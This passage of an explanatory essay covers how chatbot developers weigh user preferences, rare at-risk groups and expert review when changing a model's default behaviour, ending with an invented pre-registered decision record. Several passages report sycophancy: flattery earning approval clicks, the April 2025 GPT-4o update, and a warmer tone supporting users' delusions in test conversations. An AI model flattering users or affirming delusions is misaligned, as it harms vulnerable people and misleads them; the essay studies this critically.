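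For standard training, the worst case at this β is between 2.5 and 6.4 if nothing limits how far training can change the model. In practice, developers keep the model close to the version they started from, and the worst case can then be much larger. No method has a better worst case than Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the model toward a mix of replies that would get at least half the votes against any other mix.

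These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that deployed chatbots lose this much. Gölz and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to Arena, so its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a model below it.

Asking each person more questions might solve the problem, but collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of tastes in a population, if those tastes follow a fairly simple pattern. The time people take to choose may also show how much they care. A developer should therefore record which comparisons came from the same person, using a random code instead of a name.

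### Groups too small for a random sample

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and usually between three and 13. The developer might therefore not notice if an update doubled their number. OpenAI found such signs in only 0.01% of messages, so a sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one.

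The estimate is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its system raises some false alarms, and these can outnumber real cases when a problem is this rare. The same can happen in tests for dishonest votes.

The figure also covers only one week. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6%, if different people did each week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Those studies estimate how many people might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted signs in conversations. Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT made ill, since some would have had symptoms anyway.

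To learn how a model treats such a small group, the developer has to look for relevant cases deliberately. OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to difficult mental health conversations. In a set of 677, the clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Finding 677 affected people by random sampling would have meant sampling almost a million users.

OpenAI also tested the models on more than 1,000 conversations it chose because models were likely to fail on them. The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 92% of these conversations, according to the company's automated scoring, and the previous version did so in 27%. These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the conversations were unusually hard. A developer needs a random sample to estimate how common a problem is and a targeted test to find out how the model handles it.

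Developers still need to use judgment when they consult experts, because experts can disagree. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies. A developer could also interview people who have recovered from a crisis, and their families, who may have noticed effects that the user didn't.

### Letting users choose

Some disagreements don't need a single answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare them to choosing a restaurant as a group, where people can split up instead of taking a minority somewhere it hates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by late 2025, ChatGPT users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". A choice like this would suit most people in the tone example, since the 700 could have the warm version and the 250 could keep the old one.

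However, the developer still has to choose a default, and many people never change it. Suppose B becomes the default and 50 of the 250 people who dislike it switch back. The total against B falls from 750 to 650, so B now wins by 700 to 650. B looks acceptable because of the setting, but the 50 people B harms are no better off unless they also switch. Some of them may choose B because they enjoy the approval.

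Settings also fail when one person chooses and another is affected. A pupil would choose the model that writes the whole essay, and a man who suspects his wife of spying on him might choose the one that agrees with him. A setting also shouldn't change whether the model tells the truth about a medicine. Settings work best for matters of taste, such as length and warmth, where the person choosing is the one affected and can easily change their mind.

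### A record of the decision

When signals disagree, the developer should write down how it will weigh them before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever rule gives the answer it wanted, just as an analyst can pick a convenient population. This invented record is for a chatbot that is considering a warmer default tone:

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to make the warmer tone the default for everyone |
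| Target population | Everyone who used the chatbot in the past month. For harms, also the people around them |
| Weighting rule, fixed before the results | One person, one vote on tone. No launch if serious failures are more common than with the current tone |
| A/B test | Return visits rise by 0.3 points. The test covers current users only, and two weeks is too short to show whether they tire of the tone |
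| Thumbs ratings | Approval rises by 4 points. Few people rate, and flattery earns clicks |
| Public complaints | 900 accounts object. They chose to post, and most write in English |
| Random survey of users | 58% prefer the new tone, 24% the old one, and 18% don't mind. 40% of those asked replied |
| Harms checked | In 1,000 hard test conversations, the new tone supports a delusion in 6% and the old one in 2% |
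| Result | No launch. Staff will retrain the model and repeat the harm test |

Most of the evidence favors the new tone, and the survey suggests that the complaints come from a minority. The developer still rejects the tone because it fails a condition the developer had set in advance. The complaints may help explain the failure, so staff should read them for examples of it.

The record should include staff objections and the names or roles of the people who raised them. A written entry would have shown how plainly OpenAI's testers objected to the April 2025 GPT-4o update, and whoever approved the launch would have had to respond to it.

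The developer should then publish the population, the rule, the sample sizes and response rates, the groups it couldn't reach, and the reason for the decision. It should also publish what the decision would have been under the other rules, so readers can see how much the choice of rule mattered. It can leave out private conversations, figures for groups so small that someone could be identified, and details that would help people get around safeguards. If it overrides its rule, it should disclose that and name the person who decided.
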